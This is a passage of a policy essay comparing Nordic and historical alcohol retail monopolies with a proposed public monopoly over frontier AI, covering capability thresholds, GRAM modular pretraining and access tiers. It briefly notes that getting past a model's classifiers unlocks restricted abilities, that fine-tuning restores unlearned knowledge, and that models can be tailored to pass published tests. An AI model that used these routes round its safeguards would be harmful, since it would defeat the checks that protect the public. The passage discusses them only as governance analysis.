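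Poland provides national evidence, but it is hard to interpret. The IARC group cites a study of data from 1961 to 2008 which found that drinking rose 9 per cent when the government gave up its alcohol monopoly in 1990. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. Poland also began replacing its centrally planned economy with a market one that year. Wages, prices and the supply of imported goods all changed at the same time, so one country's sales figures are not enough to isolate the effect of ending the monopoly.

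### How good the reviews are

The Community Guide's review covered 17 studies of 12 privatisations. Stockwell and colleagues report that, across these studies, sales of the privatised drinks rose by a median of 44.4 per cent, with individual results ranging from zero to 305 per cent. Sales of other drinks fell by a median of only about 2 per cent, which suggests that drinkers mostly added the privatised drinks to what they already bought.

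Guindon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, assessed the reviews. They rate the Community Guide review at low risk of bias and two broader overviews that also cover monopolies at high risk. One of these overviews had described the underlying reviews of privatisation as "low quality". Guindon and colleagues report that label but did not give it to the Community Guide review themselves.

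A low risk of bias means that the reviewers searched for studies carefully and summarised them fairly, but the studies themselves can still be weak. The Community Guide's tables grade every study on monopolies as "fair", and several had no comparison group. The review also left out unpublished reports, which would matter if researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish. Two teams separately studied Maine and Idaho, and their estimates for the same events differ widely. In Maine, one team estimated a 137 per cent rise in wine sales and the other a 305 per cent rise.

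The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from governments that ended a monopoly, whereas a government that wanted one for frontier models would have to take over a market that private companies already run. Sweden did this on a small scale in 1977, when it moved medium-strength beer from grocers back to the state shops, and hospital stays for alcohol problems among teenagers fell by about a fifth. But that result concerns harm from how much people drink, so it offers little guidance on preventing rare misuse of AI.

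### From shop numbers to litres

Sweden still has its alcohol monopoly, Systembolaget, so researchers have estimated the effects of ending it. In *Potential consequences of replacing a retail alcohol monopoly*, Norström, Miller and colleagues (2010) projected that replacing Systembolaget with private liquor shops would lead to 17 per cent more drinking and 770 more deaths a year. If grocery stores could sell all alcohol, they projected 37.4 per cent more drinking and 2,000 more deaths a year.

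Stockwell and colleagues updated this work in 2018 for the same two versions. They estimated how six things would change, looked up how strongly each one affects sales, and then added the effects together. The table shows their assumptions and results. The percentages in each row refer to recorded sales, and the last row also includes alcohol not counted in official sales figures.

| What changes | Private liquor shops: assumption | Effect on sales | Grocery stores: assumption | Effect on sales |
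|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shops | Three times as many | +9.5% | Sixteen times as many | +16.4% |
| Sunday opening | 12 hours | +1.0% | 14 hours | +1.2% |
| Hours from Monday to Saturday | 72 instead of 50 | +3.8% | 84 instead of 50 | +4.8% |
| Average price | Up 1.4% to 6.0% | −2.8% | Up 0.7% to 3.0% | −1.4% |
| Price of the cheapest drinks | Down 12.5% to 20.6% | +13.3% | Down 15.6% to 25.7% | +16.7% |
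| Advertising | Half the reverse of an advertising ban | +2.5% | The full reverse of a ban | +5.0% |
| All drinking | | +20.0% | | +31.2% |

The separate effects add up to about 27 per cent for liquor shops and 43 per cent for grocery stores. The totals in the last row are lower because recorded sales are only part of what Swedes drink and Stockwell and colleagues expected people to bring home a little less from abroad if alcohol were easier to buy in Sweden. Average consumption among people aged 15 and over would rise from 9.2 litres a year to 11.1 with liquor shops or 12.2 with grocery sales.

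The price of the cheapest drinks is the largest item in both versions and probably the least well supported. Stockwell and colleagues had no Swedish evidence on it. They based the size of the price cut on British Columbia, where private shops sold their cheapest brands for less than government shops did, and drinkers' response on Saskatchewan, where beer sales fell by about 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the legal minimum price. Together, these figures imply that cutting the price of the cheapest beer by 19.9 per cent would raise beer sales by about 28 per cent.

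The Saskatchewan result may not apply well to Sweden. Saskatchewan's government raised the minimum legal price of alcohol, which made every cheap drink more expensive at once. A private shop that discounts one brand leaves other prices unchanged, so drinkers might respond less. Sweden's high alcohol taxes would also still apply, which limits how far a shop could cut prices. Without the effect of price cuts, the projected rise in recorded sales with private liquor shops falls by almost half.

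The estimated effect of adding shops is also uncertain. Only four studies were usable, and two of them covered much smaller changes than the tripling or sixteenfold increase in the projection. Stockwell and colleagues reanalysed Canadian data to estimate how the effect of each extra shop shrinks as the number of shops grows. The assumed number of shops has changed between projections. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that Norström and colleagues expected about 800 shops in place of 400. The 2018 team expected a tripling, partly because of Sweden's experience when it privatised pharmacies.

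Alberta provides a rough test of Stockwell and colleagues' projection that replacing Systembolaget with liquor shops would raise Sweden's alcohol sales by 20 per cent. The projection assumed that the number of outlets would triple, as it did in Alberta, and used Alberta's small rise in average prices. Total sales in Alberta rose by only about 5 per cent. Alberta had already opened parts of the trade to private sellers over twenty years, so its final step was smaller than abolishing Systembolaget would be, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 20 per cent may be too high.

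Some omissions instead make the projected increase in drinking too low. The projection leaves out the fact that private shops tend to check ages less strictly, because no study had estimated the effect on total drinking. It also leaves out the extra temptation for shoppers who pass wine while buying groceries.

The estimates also depend on how the effects are combined. Norström and colleagues multiplied them, while the 2018 team added them. Studies from the United States, Australia and Canada suggest that policies introduced together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The confidence intervals on the 2018 totals (15.3 to 24.7 per cent for liquor shops and 25.1 to 37.3 per cent for grocery stores) cover random variation in the inputs. The team acknowledges that changing the assumptions might matter more than that variation.

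### From litres to deaths

Stockwell and colleagues then converted the extra drinking into deaths by two methods. One works disease by disease. For each disease, it estimates the share of deaths that alcohol causes, using how many people drink at each level and how much each level raises the risk. It then shifts the whole population's drinking upwards and estimates the share again. The number of deaths that alcohol causes after the change is

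D × (1 − F₀) × F₁ ÷ (1 − F₁)

where D is the number of deaths from the disease now, F₀ is the share that alcohol causes now and F₁ is the share it would cause after the change. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year and alcohol causes 20 per cent of those deaths. The other 800 people would die whatever happened to the shops. If heavier drinking raised alcohol's share to 25 per cent, those 800 would make up three-quarters of a new total of about 1,067, and alcohol would cause 267 deaths instead of 200.

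This method gives 763 more deaths a year across all the diseases with private liquor shops and 1,234 more with grocery sales, increases of 47 and 76 per cent. The calculation assumes that light drinking protects some people against heart disease and diabetes, which many researchers now doubt. It therefore subtracts several hundred deaths a year that alcohol is assumed to prevent, which makes the starting total small and any percentage increase look large.

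When the diseases that drinking is assumed to help prevent are left out, the appendix tables in Stockwell and colleagues show projected deaths rising from 2,081 to 2,539 with private liquor shops, an increase of 22 per cent. The remaining 300 or so extra deaths come from conditions where the projection depends on that disputed benefit. The starting total is also uncertain. A longer University of Victoria report on the same project (2017) put the deaths that alcohol causes at 3,188 a year, with the disputed benefits left out.

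The other method uses Swedish records from 1987 to 2015, when each extra litre of alcohol per person was associated with about 17 per cent more deaths from alcoholic cirrhosis, 12 per cent more suicides and 11 per cent more deaths from injuries. Applying these ratios to the projected rise in drinking gives 850 more deaths a year with liquor shops and 1,418 with grocery sales. The method also projects about 17,400 more assaults and 4,700 more drink-driving offences with liquor shops.

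The two totals cover different causes of death, although Stockwell and colleagues take confidence from how close they are. The disease method gives 119 extra deaths from injuries, including suicide, while the historical method gives 690, nearly six times as many. The methods agree much better on liver disease, with 134 extra deaths from cirrhosis and pancreatitis in one and 160 from alcoholic cirrhosis in the other. The projections are therefore more convincing on the slow damage of heavy drinking than on accidents and violence.

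### Could a government privatise and keep the rules?

The projection assumes at every step that private sale brings more shops, longer hours and cheaper bottles. A government could in principle license private shops and still limit their number, hours and prices, so the choice between a state monopoly and a licence system, as Cook writes, "is not binary". Jan R Andersson, a Swedish MP for the Moderate Party when it led the government, wanted lower alcohol taxes and a limited number of licensed private stores. He told The Local that an earlier projection was "strange" because it ignored the cheap smuggled alcohol that teenagers could already buy at any hour.

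The 2018 projection allows for alcohol bought outside the official system, but only as a small offset. On the broader objection, Stockwell and colleagues accept that rules could in theory prevent the rise in drinking, but doubt that a government would manage it. Like Room, they point to lobbying by private sellers, who may also go to court. Scotland's parliament voted for a minimum price for alcohol in 2012, but legal challenges from the industry delayed it for six years. A government that owns the shops can change its prices with little delay. Sales data from Iowa or Alberta cannot settle this argument about politics. The argument also means that part of a monopoly's apparent effect may come from rules that a monopoly makes easier to keep.

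### Finland's choice between more monopoly and none

In *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems*, Sherk, Stockwell and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to Finland, starting from 2018. Grocers had 46 per cent of the market that year and already outsold Alko. The researchers estimated that alcohol caused 3,846 deaths in 2018 and cost society €1.51 billion in lost work, disability, hospital care and crime.

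Researchers projected that if Finland abolished its alcohol monopoly, Alko, and let about 4,800 grocery stores sell all types of alcohol, there would be 9.0 per cent more drinking, 562 more deaths and €290 million in extra costs a year. Adopting a monopoly like Sweden's would instead lead to 15.8 per cent less drinking, 834 fewer deaths and €384 million in savings. Widening the monopoly has the larger projected effect because grocers already sell so much of the alcohol Finns drink.

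The Finnish study improves on the Swedish one in one respect, because it compares real shelf prices, taken from Alko and two large grocery chains in September 2018. Identical products cost about 6.5 per cent more at Alko on average, and the cheapest drinks cost about 22 per cent less in the grocery stores. Its estimate of how drinkers respond to the cheapest prices still had to come from Canada.

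The increase in shops from 357 to 4,808 now accounts for about 16 of the 30 percentage points by which sales of stronger drinks would rise. That increase in shops is again far outside the range that anyone has studied. Since stronger drinks are only part of the market, total recorded sales would rise by 13 per cent. Allowing for fewer purchases abroad reduces the increase to 9 per cent. The margin of error for extra deaths is wide, from 57 to 1,067.

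The cost estimates leave out what drinkers would gain from easier shopping or lose under a wider monopoly. Sherk and colleagues call those losses minor but do not price them, and someone who values convenience highly could reach a different conclusion from the same figures for alcohol consumption and deaths.

### Who paid for the research, and who did it

Systembolaget paid for the 2018 projection of what would happen if it were abolished. Under the funding terms, its staff could not attend project meetings or prevent publication, and they could comment on a draft only to correct facts. Even so, the company had an obvious interest in the results.

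Systembolaget also paid for the review of opening days, hours and shop density that supplied several of the projection's estimates. Guindon and colleagues rate its findings on days and hours at high risk of bias, because it did not assess the quality of the studies it used. This flaw seems to have had little effect on the results, since a later review that they rate at low risk of bias reached a similar estimate. The Systembolaget review found that an extra day of sales a week raises drinking by 3.4 per cent, and the later review found that removing a day cuts it by 3.6 per cent. The later review was funded by the US National Institutes of Health, though the researchers declared an interest involving the National Alcohol Beverage Control Association, which represents the American monopolies.

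The field is also small. Holder, who found the large rise in Iowa, helped write both Swedish projections. Seven of the twelve researchers on the Finnish study had worked on the 2018 Swedish one. Stockwell and Room both helped write the IARC assessment. Agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never worked together. Critics of the monopolies also have commitments, as Kimball's article for a free-market think tank shows. Cook, who is sceptical about spirits but accepts the rise in wine sales, declared no financial interests and is probably the most useful single guide.

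### Why Denmark cannot settle the argument

Denmark has no retail monopoly, and people there drink more than people in Sweden. Stockwell and colleagues check their projections against consumption in Denmark and Germany, which they put at between 11 and 12 litres a year for each person aged 15 or over. That is close to what they project for a Sweden without Systembolaget. The comparison shows that the projected levels are realistic for a northern European country, but not that the monopoly explains why Swedes drink less.

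Sweden's high taxes, its limits on marketing and the legacy of its temperance movement might keep drinking below the Danish level even if grocers sold wine. *Regulating Availability*, a review of research on access to alcohol, notes that American states with monopolies generally also placed tighter restrictions on the private alcohol trade. Comparing places therefore mixes the effect of a monopoly with the effects of taxes, other rules and local attitudes to drink.

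Finland also shows why comparing countries can mislead. It has a monopoly, yet its people drank about 10.4 litres each in 2018, closer to the Danish figure than to the Swedish one. Swedish consumption fell from 10.5 litres per person in 2004 to 9.2 in 2016 while Systembolaget kept its monopoly, so something else caused the fall. The 1.3-litre drop is about two-thirds of the rise that Stockwell and colleagues expect if private liquor shops took over.

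## Which products only the monopoly may sell

Every retail monopoly needs a rule about which products it covers. The Nordic monopolies use alcohol content. Grocers may sell alcohol of up to 3.5 per cent by volume in Sweden, 4.7 per cent in Norway and, for most drinks, 8 per cent in Finland. For AI, a capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability above which special rules apply to a model, would serve the same purpose.

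Governments need such a limit because weak beer is too ordinary a purchase to confine to a few hundred shops. If Systembolaget had to sell all of it, Sweden would need many more state shops, which would also make wine and spirits easier to buy. Some reformers also hoped that easy access to beer would draw people away from spirits. Finland and Sweden both tested that idea in the 1960s.

### Finland lets grocers sell stronger beer, 1969

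In *The Paradox of Alcohol Policy*, Beauchamp describes Finland as a country where people drank little on average but often drank to get drunk. Before 1969, Finnish grocers could sell only beer with less than 2.25 per cent alcohol by weight. State liquor shops had been barred from the countryside since 1902, and nearly half the population still lived in areas without one. Reformers, including some at the monopoly itself, argued that beer and wine would teach Finns to drink more moderately.

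They had some evidence from the early 1950s, when the social scientist Pekka Kuusi, who later ran the monopoly, compared two rural towns that received a state shop selling only beer and wine with two that did not. People in the towns with shops drank less illicit liquor, and public drunkenness did not rise noticeably.

From 1 January 1969, the new law let grocers sell beer of up to 4.7 per cent alcohol. The monopoly approved almost every shop that applied for a licence, and 17,431 shops sold the beer in the first year. The table shows how much Finns drank, in litres of pure alcohol per person.

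| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 2.88 |
| 1969 | 1.58 | 0.52 | 2.11 | 4.21 |
| 1972 | 2.19 | 0.63 | 2.28 | 5.10 |
| 1975 | 2.81 | 0.97 | 2.41 | 6.19 |

Total consumption rose 46 per cent in one year, mostly because of beer. Beer did not replace spirits, and by 1975 Finns were drinking almost twice as much spirits as in 1968. Early survey results supported the reformers' case, since the average man drank less on each occasion in 1969 than the year before, but by 1976 he was drinking more than before the reform.

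The 46 per cent rise does not isolate the effect of the beer, because the same law also allowed state shops in the countryside, let many more restaurants serve alcohol and lowered the age limits. Incomes were also growing fast, though not fast enough to explain such a jump in a single year. Beauchamp cites a comparison with Sweden, where drinking had grown at a similar pace until 1969. Between 1962 and 1973, consumption rose 146 per cent in Finland and 67 per cent in Sweden. Swedish grocers had been selling stronger beer since 1965, so the comparison may understate the effect of Finland's law. Finnish researchers broadly agreed that the law had a significant effect, but that alcohol problems would probably have worsened even without it.

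### Sweden's medium-strength beer, 1965 to 1977

Sweden let grocers sell a new class of "medium beer" in 1965. A Swedish parliamentary committee report (Riksdag, 1970) defines it as beer with more than 2.8 and at most 3.6 per cent alcohol by weight, or roughly 3.5 to 4.5 per cent by volume. By then, members of parliament were already submitting motions about how much of it people drank.

According to WHO, breweries bought up three-quarters of the available poster space to advertise medium beer, and its consumption more than doubled. Shops were supposed to refuse anyone under 16, but most did not check. Schools and youth clubs reported heavy drinking among children aged 10 to 15. Österberg reports in *Availability of alcohol* that Swedes drank about 15 per cent more alcohol in total while grocers sold medium beer than before or afterwards, and did not cut back on other drinks.

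Parliament ended the experiment on 1 July 1977, after which only Systembolaget could sell beer above 3.5 per cent. Hibell, in *Utvecklingen av alkoholvanorna hos barn och ungdom*, reports from national school surveys that pupils in their ninth school year, mostly aged 15, partly switched to other beers. Between the spring of 1977 and 1979, the share of boys who drank the weaker beer still on sale in grocers rose from 40 to 70 per cent, and the share who usually drank five or more cans of it at a time rose from 5 to 24 per cent. More of them also drank strong beer, although only Systembolaget sold it. Hibell concludes that these increases did not make up for the loss of medium beer.

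Teenagers' drinking fell more clearly between 1979 and 1981, when pupils cut back on every kind of drink. The share of 18-year-old men at military enrolment who got drunk at least once a week fell from 20 per cent in 1977 to 13 per cent in 1980 and 6 per cent in 1985. Because the fall lasted eight years and included wine and spirits, it probably had other causes besides the beer rule. The fall in teenagers' hospital stays after 1977 is better evidence of the rule's effect, but it may also be partly due to this wider trend.

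A shorter Swedish trial is easier to interpret because it covered only part of the country. From November 1967, grocers in Gothenburg and two western counties could sell strong beer of 4.5 to 5.6 per cent to anyone aged 16 or over. Elsewhere, buyers still had to be at least 21 and go to Systembolaget. *Effects of increased alcohol availability during adolescence* reports that the number of outlets in the trial area rose from 26 state shops to about 1,530 grocers, and sales rose tenfold.

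The government had hoped to wean people off spirits, but it stopped the trial in July 1968 because people were drinking much more. *Do natural experiments have an important future* describes a later study of children whose mothers were pregnant during those months. At around age 30, they had less education, earned less and relied more on welfare than people born in neighbouring regions or in the years just before and after. The difference was largest for those with the longest exposure before birth, which makes alcohol a more likely cause than some other local change.

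A policy that reaches people when they are young can also have lasting effects. *Alcohol Policy in Adolescence and Subsequent Alcohol-attributable Hospitalizations and Mortality* (Luukkonen, Einiö and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1.2 million Finns born between 1950 and 1964. Finland had raised alcohol taxes and banned most alcohol advertising between 1975 and 1977. Among men who were 18 at the time, 98 in every 1,000 went to hospital because of alcohol before they turned 55, compared with 83 among those who were 13. Grocers sold medium beer throughout, so the study tests taxes and advertising rather than the strength limit.

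When beer goes on sale, it can replace some other drinking instead of adding to it. Iceland banned beer from 1915 until March 1989, when it allowed state shops and licensed restaurants to sell it. Österberg reports that Icelanders then drank considerably more beer but fewer spirits. This may be because Iceland kept beer out of grocery shops.

### Finland moves the limit again, 2018 and 2024

In January 2018 Finland raised the alcohol limit for drinks sold by grocers from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent and let them sell ready-mixed drinks made with spirits. About 350 state shops had sold the newly permitted drinks in 2017. By the end of 2018 there were 5,904 retail licences.

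The Finnish authorities expected people to drink more. *Changes in alcohol purchases from grocery stores* (Uusitalo, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2022) uses the records of 47,066 loyalty-card holders at the country's largest food retailer. The alcohol they bought as ready-mixed drinks rose by 84 per cent, from a low starting point, but their total alcohol purchases rose by only 0.04 litres a year from about 1.9, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The card records leave out purchases at the state shops, but national figures also show no overall increase, with sales falling 5.1 per cent in the monopoly's shops and rising 4.6 per cent in grocers and other outlets.

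A tax rise that added around 5 per cent to alcohol prices probably hid part of the reform's effect. The two lowest income groups bought less alcohol, while the three highest bought more. Grocers had also sold beer of 4.7 per cent for almost fifty years, so the reform only let them sell a slightly stronger version, whereas in 1969 many Finns had gained a nearby place to buy alcohol for the first time.

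The health evidence is less reassuring, but it is hard to connect to the reform. Movendi International's *When liberalization is visible in injury statistics* summarises an evaluation by the Finnish health institute, which found that about 160 more people a year died of alcohol-related diseases and poisoning in 2019 and 2020 than in 2017. Movendi, a temperance organisation, blames the new law. Without a comparison group, the rise in deaths does not show that the law caused it, especially as total sales did not rise in 2018 and the pandemic began in 2020.

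In June 2024 the limit rose to 8 per cent for fermented drinks but stayed at 5.5 per cent for drinks made with spirits. The 2018 results may be a poor guide to the effect of this rise, since the new limit allows stronger beers and changes to the limit do not always come with a tax rise. Sherk and colleagues estimate that lowering the limit to Sweden's would cut Finnish sales of drinks between 3.5 and 5.5 per cent alcohol by about 35 per cent.

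The European Commission asked Finland why grocers should be able to sell a fermented drink but not a distilled one of the same strength. Finland answered that drinks made with spirits appealed more to underage girls. The Commission wanted solid evidence and warned that a country could not cite girls' health if its real aim was to protect its own producers. Finland passed the law anyway, keeping the distinction. A limit based on how a drink is made is harder to defend than one based on strength, because alcohol does the same damage however it is made.

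### Measuring danger instead of alcohol

Swedish law could define medium beer to a tenth of a per cent because two laboratories that test the same beer will get nearly the same alcohol content, but no instrument can measure how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list three ways to estimate a model's capability. The easiest is to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can apply this rule before training starts, but like Finland's rule on spirits-based drinks, it classifies a product by how it is made rather than by what it does.

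Standard benchmarks measure performance more directly, but they become less useful if the questions have leaked into the training data or if every strong model scores near the maximum. Toh and Jain would rely mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers check whether a model gives real help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. These tests are the most relevant of the three, and a bad result is good evidence of danger, but a reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

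If a government publishes its tests, outsiders can check where the threshold lies, but developers can tailor models to pass. The United States keeps its cyber benchmark secret. Alcohol regulators do not face this trade-off, because knowing how a laboratory measures alcohol does not help brewers hide it.

### A product that keeps getting stronger

A beer of 4.7 per cent is as strong today as it was in 1969, but AI models on general sale become more capable every few months. Any capability threshold therefore soon covers a different share of the market than its designers intended.

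If the threshold were fixed, models that people use for everyday work would exceed it one after another, until the monopoly sold most of the models people wanted. A threshold set relative to the best current model would keep the restricted range small, but the models on open sale would still get more dangerous, as if Finland's alcohol limit had risen from 4.7 to 8 per cent without a vote.

Training compute drifts in the opposite direction. Toh and Jain point out that its relationship to capability changes as developers find more efficient ways to train. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. Matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would then take only 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, well under the EU's threshold.

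For rare misuse, a fixed threshold makes more sense in principle, because a model good enough for an attack remains useful to an attacker even if newer models are better. Cybersecurity may be a partial exception. Once defenders have used a strong model to find and fix weaknesses, it is less useful to attackers, so a regulator could reasonably release it after a delay. People's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed as quickly, so a limit on biological abilities would probably have to stay in place for longer.

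### Removing dangerous knowledge from a single model

A shop can put weak beer on the shelf and lock up the vodka, but a general-purpose model is harder to divide because the same training gives it all its abilities. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are one model with different safeguards, so anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use the abilities they restrict.

The surest way to keep an ability out of a model is to leave the relevant material out of its training data. But a developer that wanted to offer five combinations of abilities would then have to train five models, which is too expensive at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose instead training a single model with removable parts. Most of the team work at AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

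A method called GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module process it together. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the main network only some of the time, about half in the main experiment, so the module takes on much of the specialised knowledge. When the model trains on ordinary text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the main network learns to work with or without it. After training, the provider can switch off the virology module for customers who don't need it.

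Roland and colleagues scored how well each version predicted text on a subject as the share of a normal model's training that would give the same result. A score of 1 matches the normal model, and an ideal removal would score 0. In a trial with simple children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately trained models. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for the separate models. The scores on the removed topic are far from 0 because a model that can write ordinary stories can already predict much of a story on an unfamiliar topic.

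The more realistic experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and research papers, plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM closely matched five separately trained models, in both the capabilities it kept and those it lost, using a fifth of the training compute. A provider could also switch on several modules at once without making any of them worse, so four modules give sixteen possible combinations.

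The researchers then tried to recover the missing abilities by training each model further on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as the models that had never seen the material. A model that had learned everything and was then trained to forget the subject regained most of what it had lost. A regulator who tested that model only before the further training would have judged it safer than it was. Roland and colleagues note that an attacker with much more data or computing power could probably recover part of the ability even in models that had never seen the material.

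GRAM also worked better when only half the training text carried subject labels. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lose, while the separately trained models scored 0.85. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models grew. The team did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and has not tested the method at frontier scale or on a model further trained to be a chatbot.

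The hardest problem is that some dangerous abilities overlap with ordinary ones. A virology module can hold facts about viruses, but finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill as writing the program. Because the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, removing it from a model that programs well would probably leave much of the model's ability to break into systems. If the danger comes mostly from general reasoning, a provider can't remove the danger without spoiling the product.

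GRAM would make something like a strength limit practical where the knowledge can be separated. A private company could train the model and sell the main network to anyone, while a public body decided who may use the virology module. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could also delete sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights, so that anyone could download the rest.

### Proposals for access tiers

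A limit can have more than one step. In Finland and Norway, people can buy drinks under 22 per cent at 18 but must wait until 20 for anything stronger. Toh and Jain propose three steps for AI, each with its own access conditions.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Can people download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited ability | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
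| AI for Exploration | Research, business and software development | Registered users, with stricter checks as ability rises | For some models |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable models and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need, whose use the provider records | No |

A model's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the model would go in the highest, so a company could not move a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain would give the decision to an independent evaluation body, because developers who classify their own models have no outside check and governments that write thresholds into law move slowly.

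The scheme specifies who should have access in more detail than most earlier proposals, which concern how a developer releases a model. However, nobody has tried it, and its rule on autonomy could make the top tier very large. Autonomy is scored from 0 to 4, and a model that works for long periods and takes outside actions on its user's behalf scores at least 3, which pushes it towards the top tier even if its other abilities would not. Many businesses already use coding agents that fit this description. Giving the monopoly the whole top tier would be like having Systembolaget take over the sale of light beer, and the monopoly would have to vet those businesses too.

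## Removing the seller's profit motive

A government that restricts a product must also decide who will sell it and what the seller may earn. A private shopkeeper loses income by refusing a customer. Disinterested management is meant to remove this conflict by separating the seller's earnings from sales. Reformers have tried it for more than 170 years, but others have often still profited from higher sales, such as the town that received the surplus or the brewery that supplied the shop.

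### From Falun to Gothenburg

In 1850 the Swedish mining town of Falun gave control of its spirits trade to a single company that was to run it for the public good. A law of 1855 let other towns do the same. Gothenburg, a port with deep poverty and a habit of binge drinking spirits, followed in 1865, and the arrangement became known as the Gothenburg system.

Prominent citizens owned the Gothenburg company. Their return on capital was capped at 6 per cent according to Talbot (2015), in *Disinterested Management*, or 5 per cent according to *The Gothenburg system, monopolies and the community good*, a history of community-owned pubs. Any further profit went to public funds, mainly the town's. The company's charter committed it to reducing the number of pubs, serving hot food at moderate prices and refusing to sell spirits on credit. Managers could keep the profit on food and beer but received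 nothing from spirits, so they earned more by selling a customer dinner than another glass of *brännvin*, the local vodka.

The idea spread quickly. Bergen in Norway adopted it in 1877 and spent the profits on a theatre orchestra, fountains and a society for homeless young people, among other things.

### How the early companies fell short

The Gothenburg company controlled less of the trade than its admirers abroad believed. A British visitor reported in about 1907, in an account reprinted as Prestoungrange's *Licensing and Temperance*, that the company held licences only for spirits and that some 600 places sold beer independently of it. The company also let 23 private merchants sell better-quality spirits by the bottle, and charged them about £250 a year each.

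The company's bottle shops troubled the visitor most. In 1905 they sold about 1.2 million litres of spirits, nearly twice as much as its bars. One shop sold up to 4,000 litres on a Saturday, serving each customer in about half a minute, and anyone could buy as much as they could pay for. The company had put its bars near the docks and markets. When a resident asked why it did not move them to the hills above the city, an official replied that they would get no customers there.

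The visitor plainly preferred English brewers to Swedish reformers, and some of the account is hearsay. But the sales figures come from the company's annual report, and they show that a busy shop still sold a lot of spirits after its managers lost their commission.

The other weakness was that the town received the profits, which gave it a reason to want the bars full. Joseph Rowntree and Arthur Sherwell, British temperance reformers who admired the system, warned in 1903, in a passage that Talbot quotes, that "public cupidity" must not replace private cupidity. They wanted the law to fix in advance how the profits would be spent.

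### The Carlisle scheme

Britain's longest trial took place in and around Carlisle, near the Scottish border. In 1915 the government set up the largest munitions factory in the British Empire at nearby Gretna, and its workers took the train to Carlisle to drink. From 1916 the government bought out the local alcohol trade. Including smaller purchases elsewhere, it acquired five breweries and 235 licensed premises, and closed 123 of the worst pubs.

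Pub managers received a fixed salary and no commission on alcohol, though some earned commission on food and soft drinks. The scheme added seats, because people drink more when standing, and kept the bar areas small to discourage loitering. It made a profit every year until the government sold it to private brewers in 1973 and 1974.

Talbot considers the scheme a success, but he accepts that drunkenness in its area was not materially different from that in the rest of the country. The scheme may have brought an unusually rowdy town back to normal. Its salaried managers may also have added little to the effect of shorter opening hours and higher beer taxes, which other parts of Britain had too.

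### Fosdick and Scott's argument of 1933

As American prohibition ended, the states had to choose how liquor would be sold. Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott advised them in *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), a report commissioned by John D. Rockefeller Jr. They argued that nearly all the harm came from retailers who pushed sales. Like Room decades later, they expected licensed dealers to lobby against every restriction. They therefore wanted the state to own the shops and employ clerks with "nothing to gain from expanded sales", but they would have left brewing and distilling to private firms.

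Their plan also had practical advantages. A state that owns its stock can change prices without causing windfalls or losses for private dealers. If a neighbourhood turns against its liquor shop, the state can order it closed without having to compensate a private owner.

Fosdick and Scott had to account for South Carolina's state liquor monopoly, which ran from 1892 to 1906 and collapsed in corruption. They argued that the monopoly had never removed the profit motive. Its local agents earned more when they sold more, and politicians gave the posts to their supporters. In the monopoly's last five years, the state board openly tolerated illegal bars as long as they bought the state's liquor.

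The reply is fair about the agents' pay, but it also lets supporters explain away any failed monopoly by saying it was not truly disinterested. Fosdick and Scott admitted that no American state had tried their plan and that foreign experience was "far from conclusive".

### How Systembolaget applies the idea

The Swedish monopoly, Systembolaget, buys from about 1,290 private suppliers and treats them all alike. It does not negotiate prices. Each supplier sets its own price, and Systembolaget adds 14.7 per cent plus a fixed sum per package that depends on the type of drink. The table shows the company's own example, a 750 ml bottle of wine that costs the customer 99 kronor.

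| Part of the price | Kronor |
|---|---|
| Supplier's price | 46.30 |
| Systembolaget's 14.7 per cent | 6.81 |
| Systembolaget's fixed sum for a bottle of wine | 5.40 |
| Alcohol tax | 20.62 |
| VAT | 19.78 |

The fixed sum for alcohol-free wine is 5.92 kronor, so at the same purchase price Systembolaget earns slightly more on a bottle without alcohol than on one with it. A brewery can't win a better place in the shop by offering a bigger discount, as it could with a supermarket.

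Systembolaget does not tie shop managers' pay to sales. It does not advertise drinks, and its staff never encourage a customer to buy an extra bottle. It also avoids favouring brands. The company considered linking its products to online wine reviews but found that the review sites either sold wine or linked to shops that did, according to *Systembolaget*, a case study Fredberg and Pregmark wrote with help from the company's staff. A customer in the far south can order beer from a small brewery in the far north on the same terms as someone next door to the brewery, and Systembolaget pays for the transport.

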